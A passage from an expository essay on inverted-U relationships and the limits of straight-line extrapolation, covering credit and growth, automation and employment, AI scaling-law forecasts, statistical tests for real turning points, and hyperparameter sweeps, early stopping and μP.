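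Cline continued the argument in *Further Statistical Debate on "Too Much Finance"*, this time against OECD research that fitted a straight line with a negative slope. He pointed out that such a line seems to imply that the best amount of finance is zero. The slope became positive when he measured income by purchasing power and stopped adjusting for fixed differences between countries.

The 2026 results also include regressions on the logarithm of credit, which fit a curve that flattens but can't turn down. For 1970–1989, the logarithmic regression accounts for 24.3% of the variation in growth and the quadratic accounts for 24.6%. The quadratic has one more coefficient to adjust, so a gain this small is no evidence for a peak. For 2000–2019, the figures are 34.7% and 36.7%, which slightly favours the quadratic. The 30-year comparisons are similar, with almost no difference for 1970–1999 and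 a clearer advantage for the quadratic for 1990–2019.

In data that follow the same countries over time, the evidence for a peak also comes mainly from recent decades. Arcand and colleagues found no significant reversal in ten-year growth periods ending by 2000, and the estimated turning point was above 200% of GDP. When they included periods up to 2019, the reversal was significant and the estimated turning point was 94% of GDP. But when they limited each test to a 30-year window, the test for a peak was no longer significant in windows ending after 2015, which they attribute to limited data.

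They also acknowledge two later critiques. In 2021, Maxime Fajeau argued that some of the earlier estimates relied on weak statistical methods. In 2022, Cho, Desbordes and Eberhardt compared changes in countries that reached high levels of finance with changes in others, and found no evidence that more finance reduced growth, even at very high levels.

The evidence for diminishing benefits from credit is therefore good. Credit was clearly linked to higher growth in the earlier data, but the link was much weaker in the later data. Researchers still dispute whether the effect becomes negative, and estimates of the turning point have varied too much between periods for a government to use them as a limit.

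### Automation and jobs

The economist James Bessen described an inverted U in employment that developed over generations. In American textiles, steel and car manufacturing, employment grew for decades before it fell, even though machines steadily reduced the labour needed for each unit of output. He attributes this to changes in demand. At first, many people wanted more cloth, steel or cars than they could afford, so lower prices greatly increased sales. Later, most buyers had nearly all they wanted, so further price cuts increased sales only a little.

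The arithmetic is short. If each worker produces A units, an industry that sells Q units employs Q/A workers. If prices fall in proportion as productivity rises, then

growth in employment = (ε − 1) × growth in productivity

where ε is now the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Automation adds jobs while ε is above 1 and removes them once it is below 1.

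Suppose an industry sells 100/(1 + p²) units at price p. The price starts at 10, productivity grows by 3% a year, and wages stay at 1.

| Year | Price | Units sold | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 9.9 |
| 40 | 3.1 | 9.6 | 29.5 |
| 78 | 1.0 | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| 120 | 0.3 | 92.3 | 26.6 |
| 156 | 0.1 | 99.0 | 9.8 |

Employment rises for 78 years, longer than anyone's career, and then falls, although productivity grows at the same rate throughout and sales never fall. A straight line through the first two rows predicts 69 workers in year 120, more than twice the actual number. The number of jobs added each year increases until about year 48, so a forecaster who looked only at employment would still see growth speeding up 30 years before the peak. The percentage growth rate gives an earlier sign of the decline, as it does for the word "happy" in the steering example, falling from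 2.9% a year at the start to 2.4% in year 40.

Historical employment figures can show a reversal, but they can't show by themselves that satisfied demand caused it. American textile mills, steelworks and car factories also lost business to foreign producers. To separate the two causes, a researcher would need data on total purchases, including imports. If purchases per person stopped growing while prices kept falling, that would support Bessen's explanation.

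By the same reasoning, AI's effect on employment in an occupation depends on how much more of its output people would buy at a lower price. If AI halves the labour needed for each unit of work and the price halves too, employment rises only if sales more than double. Past employment growth doesn't show whether that will happen, because demand may have been elastic at the old price but may not be at the new one. This reasoning also applies only if people still do part of the work. If AI does all of it, extra sales create no jobs in that occupation.

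### Ranking the four cases

The peak in revenue from a wage tax has the strongest support, because the tax raises nothing at a rate of 0% and little or nothing at 100%. But the location of the peak is uncertain by at least 20 percentage points, so knowing that it exists is little help in predicting what any particular tax cut would do.

Employment under automation rose and then fell in three large industries. A simple mechanism accounts for this, though it is less certain how much of the decline came from satisfied demand.

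The relationship between credit and growth comes third. The peak appears in many periods and in data from about 100 countries, but a curve that levels off fits the early decades equally well, and differences in income could explain at least part of the later fall.

Of the economic examples, the inverted U between competition and innovation is the weakest as a general rule. The reversal in the British data survived a sceptical reanalysis, unlike many published inverted Us, but those data cover 17 industries in one country, and American data did not show the same reversal.

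## How wrong can a straight-line forecast be, and when does it hold?

Extending a straight line means assuming the slope will stay the same. If the slope changes at a steady rate, the error grows with the square of the distance extrapolated.

### How the error grows

Suppose a forecaster knows the outcome and the slope of a curve f at one point, x₀, and extends the tangent to x₀ + h. The forecast is f(x₀) + f′(x₀)h. Let M be the largest curvature between the two points, so that the slope never changes by more than M per unit of input. After a distance s, the true slope can differ from the forecaster's by at most Ms. Adding up those differences along the way gives the largest possible error:

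∫₀ʰ Ms ds = ½Mh²

Doubling the distance therefore quadruples the largest possible error. The table applies this to 10√x − x, starting from x = 16, where the outcome is 24, the slope is 0.25 and M is 0.039.

| x | Forecast | Actual outcome | Error | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25.0 | 24.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 25 | 26.3 | 25.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 36 | 29.0 | 24.0 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| 49 | 32.3 | 21.0 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
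| 100 | 45.0 | 0.0 | 45.0 | 137.8 |

Up to the peak at x = 25, the forecast gets the direction right but overstates the gain (2.25 instead of 1). Beyond the peak, it gets the direction wrong too, predicting a gain of 0.25 from each extra unit when each one does harm.

The same reasoning gives a minimum distance to the peak. A slope of 0.25 that changes by at most 0.039 per unit can't reach zero in fewer than 6.4 units, so the peak must lie beyond x = 22.4. But to use either result, the forecaster must know M over the range of the forecast, where there are no measurements. At a kink, the slope changes all at once, so no value of M is large enough.

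Forecasters usually have to estimate the slope as well. Suppose they draw a line through two points a distance w apart, and each measurement may be wrong by up to e. Extending the line a distance h past the second point can then add up to e(1 + 2h/w) to the forecast's error. If h is nine times w, that is up to 19e.

### Two curves that agree where the measurements are

The curves y = x and y = 1.1x − 0.1x² differ by at most 0.025 between x = 0 and x = 1. By x = 10, the first has risen to 10, while the second has peaked at x = 5.5 and fallen to 1.

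It takes many measurements between 0 and 1 to tell these two curves apart. If each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 100 measurements are needed at each of x = 0, 0.5 and 1 before the bend is twice its standard error. Doubling the range makes the bend four times as large, so six measurements at each of x = 0, 1 and 2 are enough.

Even perfect measurements between x = 0 and x = 1 wouldn't determine the value at x = 10. A curve that equals x up to x = 1 and x − (x − 1)²/9 after that matches the straight line exactly over the measured range, but at x = 10 it gives 1 where the line gives 10. The forecaster has to add an assumption, such as a limit on the curvature or a formula that has worked in similar cases. Gao and colleagues could predict how gold reward would change under heavier optimisation because they had already chosen a formula with a peak.

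### Arguing from someone else's slope

People also make this mistake without drawing a line. The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg gives an example in *Math vs. Reaganomics* (Salon, 2014), an excerpt from his book *How Not to Be Wrong*. Daniel J. Mitchell of the libertarian Cato Institute had asked why Barack Obama was trying to make America more like Sweden when Swedes were trying to be less like Sweden.

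If prosperity falls steadily as the welfare state grows, a smaller welfare state would help both Sweden and America. But if prosperity peaks somewhere between the American and Swedish levels, Sweden would gain by shrinking its welfare state and America by expanding its own. Ellenberg uses the term "false linearity" for the assumption that if a smaller welfare state would help Sweden, it would help America too.

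Mitchell replied that he also believes in an inverted U. He has often promoted the Rahn curve, which plots economic performance against the size of government. He puts the peak at a public sector of about 10% of GDP, with both America and Sweden well past it. If he is right, both countries are on the same side of the peak, and his advice doesn't depend on a straight line. The two men disagree about where the peak is, and neither man's drawing is evidence for its location.

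The argument for more spending can fail in the same way. If a country did well after expanding its welfare state, that shows at most that it started below the peak. A further expansion, or a similar one in a country that already spends more, might do harm.

### Predicting test scores from scale

Before paying to train a large model, AI developers routinely extrapolate to predict what it will be able to do. They use scaling laws, formulas that predict results from a model's size, training data or training computation. These formulas work well for pretraining loss, which is the model's error in predicting text during its initial training, but less well for performance on specific tasks, such as exams.

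In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) ran five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests to find where predictability is lost. They measured how closely the score on each question followed training computation. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of the probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with computation for about 90% of questions. When they divided that probability by the total probability of all the answer choices, that share fell to 40%. Scoring each answer only as right or wrong lowered it further.

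The loss comes from how the model spreads probability over the wrong answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 40% gets the question right if the other 60% is spread evenly over three wrong answers, and wrong if it all goes to one of them. This can also make results reverse as models get larger. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, a medium-sized model gives them 20% and 30%, and a large one gives them 50% and 35%. The probability of the right answer rises with size, but the small and large models get the question right while the medium-sized one gets it wrong.

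Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these errors don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong answer to another can change a score without any opposite change elsewhere. They suggest forecasting each wrong answer's probability separately. That may be difficult, since the probability of the wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude for a given probability of the right one.

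Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of scaling. On only 18 of them (39%) did performance improve smoothly and follow a straight line after they transformed the loss. They classified the other 28 as getting worse with scale, changing direction, improving only noisily, showing no trend or improving suddenly. Not all of these 28 tasks (61%) reversed, because a straight line can also fail when performance improves noisily or suddenly.

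The shape also depended on how researchers set up the test. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the earlier study but followed a clean trend in another that gave the models more answer choices. On BoolQ, performance showed no trend in a study whose models covered a narrow range of losses, but a clearer one in a study with a wider range. Lourie, Hu and Cho based these comparisons on only two projects, and they acknowledge that better methods may make task performance more predictable.

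### Opposite trends in a flat average

On some tests, scores barely change as models grow and then suddenly improve, a pattern called emergence. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested 56 models on the 14,042 questions of the MMLU exam, sorted into ten levels of difficulty. With more training computation, performance on the hardest questions fell and then rose, while performance on the easiest rose, fell and rose again. The two trends roughly cancelled out before the sudden improvement, so a straight line fitted to the average score up to that point would have predicted almost no progress.

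Some of this pattern may come from how the questions were sorted. Wu and Lo called a question easy if models from before the jump gave its right answer a high probability on average. If the smallest models do little better than guess, performance on "easy" questions has to rise at some point, and performance on "hard" ones may have to fall. One question in the easiest group is roughly what percentage of Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. Small models gave the right answer, 90%, a probability of 0.44, and gave the options 70%, 50% and 30% progressively lower probabilities. That looks more like a preference for the first or largest option than knowledge of history. But the sorting can't explain the later improvement, because it didn't use any models past the jump.

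Wu and Lo then used the separate trends to forecast accuracy. Using only models from before the jump, they fitted one curve to the easiest third of questions and another to the hardest third, and averaged the two. On MMLU this predicted the jump, while an S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. But they chose the formulas, including a degree-five polynomial for the easy questions, after seeing the shapes of the trends. Such a polynomial can turn up to four times, and the data barely constrain it outside their range. The result shows that splitting an average can reveal useful information, but it is weaker evidence than a forecast made before the jump.

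### Formulas that can bend

The usual scaling laws can't predict a reversal at all. They are power laws, in which the error is proportional to a power of the input, sometimes with a constant added, and such a curve either always falls or always rises. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or "break", it is

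y = a + bx^(−c₀) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is usually an error, and a is the level it approaches if it keeps falling. The break is at x = d. On logarithmic axes, c₀ sets the slope before the break, c₁ sets how much the slope changes, and f sets how gradual the change is.

This formula was compared with four earlier ones, each fitted to smaller amounts of training data and tested on larger amounts. It extrapolated best on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while the runner-up was best on 14% and 10%. It could also extrapolate curves that contained double descent. The formula led the other four by a large margin, but its errors could still be large.

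The formula forecasts much better from data that extends past a bend than from data that stops before it. When Caballero and colleagues trained a model to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve accurately only if they included results for training sets of at least 720 examples, well past the bend.

The formula shows why a sharp bend is so hard to detect in advance. Take a = 0, c₀ = 0.5, c₁ = −1 and f = 0.1. The error then falls in proportion to 1/√x before the break and rises in proportion to √x after it. When x is half its value at the break, the coming reversal changes the error by only 0.01%, which is too little for any realistic experiment to detect. When x is four times its value at the break, the error is four times what the first power law predicts. A larger f would make the bend more gradual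 and easier to detect early.

Adding more breaks doesn't solve this problem, because a formula with enough breaks can fit almost any smooth curve, so many different forecasts fit the same data. But *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods estimate only a single curve.

### Where extrapolation works

Pretraining loss is the best-known success. In the most common formula, a model with N parameters trained on D tokens has the loss

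L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the error that no amount of scale removes. This is not a straight line in model size. If the removable error halves each time the model becomes ten times larger, it might go from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A straight line through the first two values, plotted against size, predicts −4.5 for the third, which is impossible. On logarithmic axes, the three points lie exactly on a line. The extrapolation works because researchers found axes on which the curvature is close to zero, and kept finding that it stayed there.

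Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tested how far such a law extrapolates. They fitted it to models of 4 to 34 million parameters, and it accurately predicted the loss of a model with 268 million, about eight times the size of the largest in the fit. But the law appeared only when they tuned the models thoroughly. When they tried four combinations of settings (such as learning rates) at each size, they could see no law, and its predictions became accurate only when they tried 256 combinations.

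Extending the law further magnified small errors. When the researchers fitted it to separate samples of 128 runs at each of four sizes, the curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger sizes, mostly because the estimates of E varied so much. This affected a choice between two ways of arranging a network's normalisation steps. In the extrapolation, the design that did worse in their tests eventually overtook the other if each had its own E, but not if both had the same E. They chose the design that did better near the data and was easier to tune.

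A scaling law for loss can lead to a bad decision even when loss is predictable. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that developers should increase parameters much faster than data. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. According to Lourie and colleagues (2026), developers who followed the 2020 result trained their models on too little data.

### Trends at the frontier

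Forecasters also extrapolate from the best models' performance over time. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Globaia, a website that plots the index, Epoch arbitrarily fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

In data up to December 2025, the highest score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Epoch AI later estimated the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't write out reasoning before they answer.

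The accuracy of a straight-line forecast can depend on when it is made. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists the model's score as 167. A line starting from GPT-4's score of about 126 in March 2023 and rising 8 points a year gives 154 for September 2026. That is 13 points too low, or about two-thirds of the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. A line starting from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 and rising 15 points a year gives 166, about 1 point too low.

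This check was made afterwards, and Epoch AI's occasional recalculations can shift old scores by a few points. Epoch AI also calls extending the trend a "naive forecast". Still, the newer slope came from data that ended nine months before GPT-6 Astra appeared, so its success didn't come from being fitted to that model's score.

The trend in AI models' time horizons also steepened. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon as the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes with a 50% success rate. This horizon grows roughly exponentially, so Epoch AI takes its logarithm before looking for a straight line. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth per year) but every 89 days since 2024 (17-fold).

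The faster figure may overstate the growth rate. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of about four months, or eightfold growth in a year, although it measured the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have reached that level, so nobody can tell from these tasks whether the trend has since continued, sped up or slowed.

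### Why a record can't fall

These frontier trends don't show that adding more of any particular input keeps helping. A frontier plots the best result so far, so a worse result leaves it unchanged. If the result were 10√x − x and developers could vary only x, the frontier would rise to 25 at x = 25 and then stay flat, even though larger values of x give worse results.

The record can keep rising if developers improve something besides the amount of input. Suppose the outcome is 10√x − cx, where x is the amount of input, and developers halve the harm per unit, c, every year, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. The best amount of input goes from 25 to 100 to 400, and the record from 25 to 50 to 100. Someone who sees only the record finds that it doubles each year as developers use four times as much input, but using 100 units in the first year would have given a score of 0.

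This happens in real development whenever someone sweeps a setting and keeps the best value. The scaling law for pretraining loss is a frontier of this kind, because Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted it to the best runs at each size. Only 7.9% of the settings they tried on the smallest model came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% on a model with 134 million parameters. The law predicts what a well-tuned model will achieve, but it can't be used to predict what will happen if a developer raises the learning rate.

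Measurement error can also raise the record score. Epoch AI gives o1-mini a 90% range of about 133 to 138, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. If 100 models had the same true score and independent errors of that size, the highest measured score would be about 4 points too high on average, which is too little to explain a rise of 14 points a year.

A record can't fall, so a forecast that it will keep rising can get the size of the change wrong but can't predict a gain where there is a loss. This makes a frontier safer to extrapolate than the response to a single input, but it also makes the forecast less useful for deciding how much of that input to use.

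### When the expected fall doesn't come

A straight-line forecast can get even the direction of change wrong. *Harnessing the Power of LLMs in Practice* (2023) reports that larger models had been doing worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect, but GPT-4 reversed the decline. Extending the earlier trend would have predicted a further drop.

Supporters of Ronald Reagan's tax cuts made a similar mistake about where the Laffer curve peaks. In 1974, the top American income tax rate was 70%, and it was plausible that a lower rate would raise more revenue, but Reagan's supporters claimed that it definitely would. According to the economist Greg Mankiw, whom Ellenberg quotes, revenue from personal income taxes fell by 9% per person after inflation between 1980 and 1984, even though average income rose by 4%.

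A comparison of two years can't isolate the effect of the cuts, but it doesn't support the idea that total revenue was past its peak. Mankiw also notes that the richest taxpayers, who had been paying the 70% rate, paid more tax afterwards. The expected reversal may have occurred for that small group.

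## How can one show that a turning point is real, and find it in time?

### Why a significant squared term proves too little

As the dispute over patents and innovation showed, a parabola fitted to a logarithm can have a peak that the logarithm lacks. For example, the best-fitting parabola for ln x at the integers from 1 to 10 peaks at x = 9.7, inside the data. Its squared term would count as highly significant by the usual test, because the coefficient is 6.5 times its standard error.

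A significant squared term shows that a curve fits better than a straight line, but not that the outcome ever falls. Researchers have often taken it as proof of a reversal, sometimes after checking that the fitted peak lies within the data. But a quadratic fitted to ln x, which always rises, can also peak within the data. Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn (2014) report that the dozen or so papers they looked through on U-shapes in economics and psychology relied on the squared term (*Thirty-somethings are Shrinking and Other U-Shaped Challenges*, on the blog Data Colada).

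### Testing the slope at both ends

An inverted U has to rise at the low end of the data and fall at the high end. Lind and Mehlum (2010), in *With or Without U?*, turn this into a test. For a parabola y = a + bx + cx², the slope at any x is b + 2cx. The researcher

1. chooses a range, usually from the smallest x in the data to the largest;
2. calculates the slope at each end, with its standard error;
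3. tests whether the slope at the low end is significantly above zero;
4. tests whether the slope at the high end is significantly below zero.

Both tests must succeed, so the overall p-value is the larger of the two. (One sentence in the 2007 working paper seems to accept either one, but the paper's formula requires both.) Equivalently, the inverted U is significant at the 5% level if the 90% confidence interval for the peak, −b/2c, lies entirely inside the range.

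In the working paper, Lind and Mehlum try this on the Kuznets curve, the idea that inequality first rises and then falls as a country gets richer. They used 232 observations from 29 countries. The squared term was 2.9 times its standard error, but the downward slope at the rich end was only 1.85 times its standard error (a p-value of about 0.03). The estimated peak was at an income of roughly $5,400 per person, with an interval from $1,700 to $14,500. So the data support a peak, if a parabola is the right shape for the curve, but they locate it only very roughly.

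The test is unreliable when that condition doesn't hold. For example, ln x has no turning point. On ln x from 1 to 10, the test correctly finds none, because the fitted slope at x = 10 is barely negative and far from significant. On ln x at every whole number from 1 to 100, it wrongly finds one, because the parabola's slope at x = 100 is negative by 4.7 standard errors. The test treats the gap between the logarithm and the parabola as random noise, so more data make the wrong answer look more certain.

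*Bootstrapping Confidence Levels for Hypotheses about Quadratic (U-Shaped) Regression Models* (Wood, 2009) offers a more readable version. The researcher draws new samples from the data at random, with repeats, and refits the curve to each. The share of refitted curves with an inverted U gives a confidence level for the shape, and the spread of their peaks shows how uncertain the peak's location is. If the fitted curve is a parabola, though, this method would also find a peak in the logarithm, which has none.

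### Two separate lines

If a curve never falls, a straight line fitted to any stretch of it can't slope downwards, apart from noise. This holds whatever the curve's formula, and Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, builds a test on it. The manual for the software package *twolines* gives the steps. The program

1. fits a flexible smooth curve to the data;
2. finds its highest point, leaving out the ends;
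3. adjusts the breakpoint from there by a rule called Robin Hood, which gives the weaker line more statistical strength at the expense of the stronger one;
4. estimates one line on each side of the breakpoint;
5. reports an inverted U only if the first line slopes up, the second slopes down, and each slope is significant by itself.

The two lines don't have to meet. Forcing them to would let the data on one side affect the slope on the other, and Simonsohn warns that this can produce a very high rate of false positives.

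Simonsohn used simulated data to compare the two-lines test with fitting a parabola. In some realistic situations, the parabola falsely indicated a U-shape 100% of the time, even with the stricter test of the slopes at both ends. In others, it never detected a real U-shape, however large the sample. An early version of the two-lines test, by Nelson and Simonsohn, split the data at the parabola's peak, which was the least powerful of the breakpoints Simonsohn tried.

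The test has given mixed results on real data. A psychology paper reported that teams with too many stars do worse in both basketball and football. In Nelson and Simonsohn's early version of the test, the downward line was significant for basketball (p = 0.026) but not for football (p = 0.53). The British data on competition and innovation passed the test easily.

The test itself also had to be corrected. Yair Heller found a case in which its false-positive rate was about 20%, because the noise was larger on one side of the breakpoint than on the other. Simonsohn fixed this by using robust standard errors, which don't assume equal noise everywhere. Andrew Gelman praised the exchange in *Post-publication review succeeds again! (Two-lines edition.)* (2017), though he doesn't accept the significance-testing framework both men used. In a comment on the post, Dean Eckles pointed out that the case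 for the method rested on simulations and informal arguments, with no proof.

In *Goldilocks vs. Robin Hood*, Ganz (2022) generated more than 200,000 data sets from 405 curves, some rising throughout and some with a peak. His method compares three fits that allow no turning point, exactly one, or several. He reports that it controlled false positives better than the two-lines test and detected more of the real peaks. He also reports that combining the two methods was useful.

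### One sweep, two verdicts

Suppose a developer tests two models at ten values of some setting and gets these scores.

| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 55 | 63 | 67 | 69 | 70 | 70 | 71 | 70 | 71 |
| Model B | 40 | 55 | 63 | 67 | 69 | 70 | 69 | 67 | 64 | 60 |

A visibly levels off and B turns down, but both have an inverted U by Lind and Mehlum's test. The parabola for A peaks at 7.4, and its slopes of 8.9 at the low end and −3.7 at the high end are both significant (p = 0.01 for the high end). The end slopes for B are 10.4 and −7.1.

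A simple version of the two-lines test splits the data between 6 and 7 and fits a line to each side. The left-hand line is the same for both models and rises by 5.6 points per unit. On the right, A's line rises by 0.2 per unit and B's falls by 3.0. B's decline is significant (p = 0.01) even with four points, so only B passes. Moving the breakpoint doesn't make A pass, because no line through its last few scores slopes down.

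The fall in the parabola comes from A's first three scores. A parabola that climbs steeply and then flattens has to turn down, because it cannot stay flat. If the developer drops those three scores and refits, the downward slope at the high end is no longer significant.

In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) found the same fault in a published study of AI and creativity. In that study, 188 workers rated how much they used AI from 1 to 7, and their supervisors rated how creative the workers were. A fitted parabola peaked at 4.5. But 38% of the workers had scores below 2 and fewer than 10% had scores of 6 or more, so the steep rise among light users determined the parabola's fall among heavy users. When Simonsohn removed the light users, the peak disappeared. The two-lines test gave a p-value of 0.81.

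### Where false peaks come from

Sparse data at high values can alone create a false peak in a fitted curve. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, shows the same problem for a U-shape, using simulated data from a curve that only falls. About 95% of the points lay below x = 60. A parabola fitted to the data matched those points well, then turned upwards where there were hardly any points. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because most of the new points would also fall below 60.

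Kostyshak's own test doesn't assume a formula for the curve. It smooths the data just enough to leave a curve with at most one valley and no peak, then checks whether that took an implausible amount of smoothing. Curves that only fall or only rise also fit this description, and they also count as "quasi-convex", the general class discussed in *Testing nonparametric shape restrictions* (2019). A researcher who wants to show a U-shape must rule out those curves separately.

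Even when a fall in the data is real, the input may not have caused it, because people and models often choose their own dose. Suppose each hour of tutoring adds 2 points to a student's exam score, but the students who take ten hours started 30 points behind those who take two. The ten-hour group will score 14 points lower, though tutoring helped everyone in it. The same problem arises with reasoning length when a model decides for itself how long to think, and with whole countries in Cline's example of doctors and telephones. Experimenters can address it by assigning the dose, preferably at random.

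When researchers can't assign the dose, they adjust for other variables, which only works if they model those variables properly. Kostyshak studied the well-known finding that life satisfaction is lowest in middle age, using surveys from 98 countries. Much of the U-shape disappeared once he allowed satisfaction with money to have a flexible effect, which fitting a parabola didn't reveal.

A ceiling on the measure usually turns a rise into a plateau, but it can also produce a fall. Suppose a test caps scores at 100. At a low setting, a model scores 95 every time. At a higher setting, it would score 88 or 108 with equal probability without the cap, averaging 98. The cap reduces 108 to 100, so the measured average falls to 94. A limit on answer length can have a similar effect when a test marks unfinished answers wrong, because longer reasoning is more likely to be cut off, regardless of its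 quality.

Training runs with identical settings give different results because the starting weights and data order are random. If ten settings are equally good and a developer trains one model at each, the best score will fall on one of the eight middle settings 80% of the time and look like a peak. If the standard deviation between runs is 1 point, it takes eight runs at each of two settings before a real difference of 1 point between them is twice its standard error. The dip that Dahiya and Blondin reported in Pythia is convincing partly because it reappeared in all nine further runs of the smallest model.

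*Calibrating p-values in 'flexible' piecewise regression models* (2014) warns that trying every possible breakpoint and keeping the one that fits best raises the rate of false positives. A developer can avoid this by locating the suspected turning point in one set of runs and testing it on new ones.

Finally, an average can fall because the mix of cases being averaged changes. Suppose extra reasoning raises accuracy from 90% to 92% on easy questions and from 40% to 45% on hard ones. If four-fifths of the questions tested with short reasoning are easy, but only three-tenths of those tested with long reasoning are, the average falls from 80% to 59%. Using the same questions at every setting removes this false peak. It doesn't remove the peak in majority voting, because that peak occurs even with a fixed set of questions.

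### Sweeps and searches

All of these tests need data from both sides of the peak, so a developer who hasn't reached it yet needs another way to look for it.

When the rough size of the best setting is unknown, a sweep should multiply the setting by a constant factor at each step. Nine learning rates spaced equally from 0.0001 to 1 would include only one below 0.1, the limit in the earlier example of gradient descent, and the other eight would make training diverge. Spacing them evenly in the logarithm, at two per factor of ten, puts six of the nine below the limit. The best of these would be 0.032, and the true optimum, 0.095, lies between it and the next value up.

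Three settings bracket a peak when the middle one gives a better result than the other two. If the best setting is at the edge of the sweep, the developer has to extend the sweep to bracket the peak. For example, repeatedly doubling x from 1 to 64 in 10√x − x gives 9, 12.1, 16, 20.3, 24, 24.6 and 16. The best result is at x = 32, so if the curve has a single peak, it lies between 16 and 64.

Golden-section search then narrows the bracket with one new test at a time. It starts with two tests inside the bracket, one at a fraction r of the bracket's length from each end, and discards the part between the worse test and the end nearest to it. The better test can be reused in the next round if r² = 1 − r, which gives r ≈ 0.618. Each further test therefore shrinks the bracket to 61.8% of its length.

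The first two tests between 16 and 64, placed on a logarithmic axis, are at 27.2 and 37.7 and give 24.95 and 23.70. The first result is higher, so the peak must be below 37.7. A test at 22.2 gives 24.92, slightly less than the result at 27.2, so the peak is above 22.2. A test at 30.8 gives 24.70, so the peak is below 30.8. These four tests narrow the range to between 22.2 and 30.8, and the true peak is at 25.

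One of those decisions depended on a difference of less than 0.04, which noise could easily have reversed. Near a smooth peak this hardly matters, since all the candidates are almost equally good. A second peak is a more serious problem. In the example of the tricked answers, best-of-n quality peaked at 15 answers, fell, and then climbed past its old high, so a search that began near 15 would never find the better region. Only a coarse sweep of the whole feasible range protects against this. Golden-section search also has to run one setting at a time, because each new setting depends on the previous result. If a training run takes weeks and several can run at once, a second, finer sweep inside the bracket will probably be faster.

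### An independent measure and early stopping

When the variable is training time, a single run passes through every shorter training time, so developers don't have to train a new model for each point on the curve. In early stopping, they regularly test the model on examples held out from training and save a copy each time the result improves. They stop after a set number of tests without improvement, called the patience, and go back to the best copy. Training continues past the peak, but this wastes only the extra computation.

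The measure must be one that training doesn't optimise. Error on the training examples usually keeps falling after error on new ones has begun to rise, and proxy reward keeps rising after gold reward has peaked. A developer who optimises a proxy can collect a small number of more reliable judgements at intervals and stop when they become less favourable. HedgeTune applies the same idea to best-of-n.

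A measure becomes less independent each time someone uses it to make a choice. The best score among many saved copies is usually too high, as is a record score at the frontier. The developer should therefore measure the chosen copy again on data that wasn't used to choose it.

Choosing the patience, which is how long to keep training without improvement, means guessing whether performance will recover. Early in training, Pythia got worse at choosing the right name before it became nearly perfect, so a developer who stopped at the first drop would have kept an almost untrained model. Large networks with double descent also improve again after a long decline. More patience guards against stopping too soon, but wastes more training when the decline is permanent.

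The overtraining that Springer and colleagues describe is harder to catch, because it appears only after fine-tuning. During training, the developer would have to fine-tune some of the saved copies and test the results, but this still takes far less compute than discovering the problem at the end.

### Tuning a small model first

A sweep on the largest models is too expensive, so developers tune a small one and carry its settings over. This approach fails if the peak moves with size, as it often does for the learning rate. Adam, the usual training procedure for language models, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, however small the gradient. Each unit adds up inputs from the whole layer before it. If that layer is twice as wide, twice as many small changes add up, mostly in the same direction, and the unit's output moves about twice as far. The best learning rate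 for the small model is therefore too high for the large one.

Maximal update parametrisation, or μP, compensates for this. It sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate according to the network's width, so that one training step changes the activations by about the same amount at every width. With Adam, the learning rate of the inner layers is inversely proportional to width, so a rate of 0.01 at a width of 256 becomes about 0.0006 at 4,096. The developer still tunes a single base rate, and its best value should not change with width.

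Yang, Hu and colleagues introduced this use of μP in *Tensor Programs V* (2022). They tuned a model with 40 million parameters and carried the settings over to one with 6.7 billion, which beat the published results of a GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning took 7% as much compute as training the large model. They also warned that settings meant to prevent overfitting, such as weight decay (a steady shrinking of the weights), do not carry over.

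Later work found more limits. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and Dey and colleagues showed in *Don't Be Lazy* (2025) that the best learning rate can still shift with the number of layers. Their extended set of rules, CompleteP, kept the best rate stable in their tests. Larger models also tend to train on more text, and Bjorck and colleagues found in *Scaling Optimal LR Across Token Horizons* (2024) that longer training calls for a lower rate.

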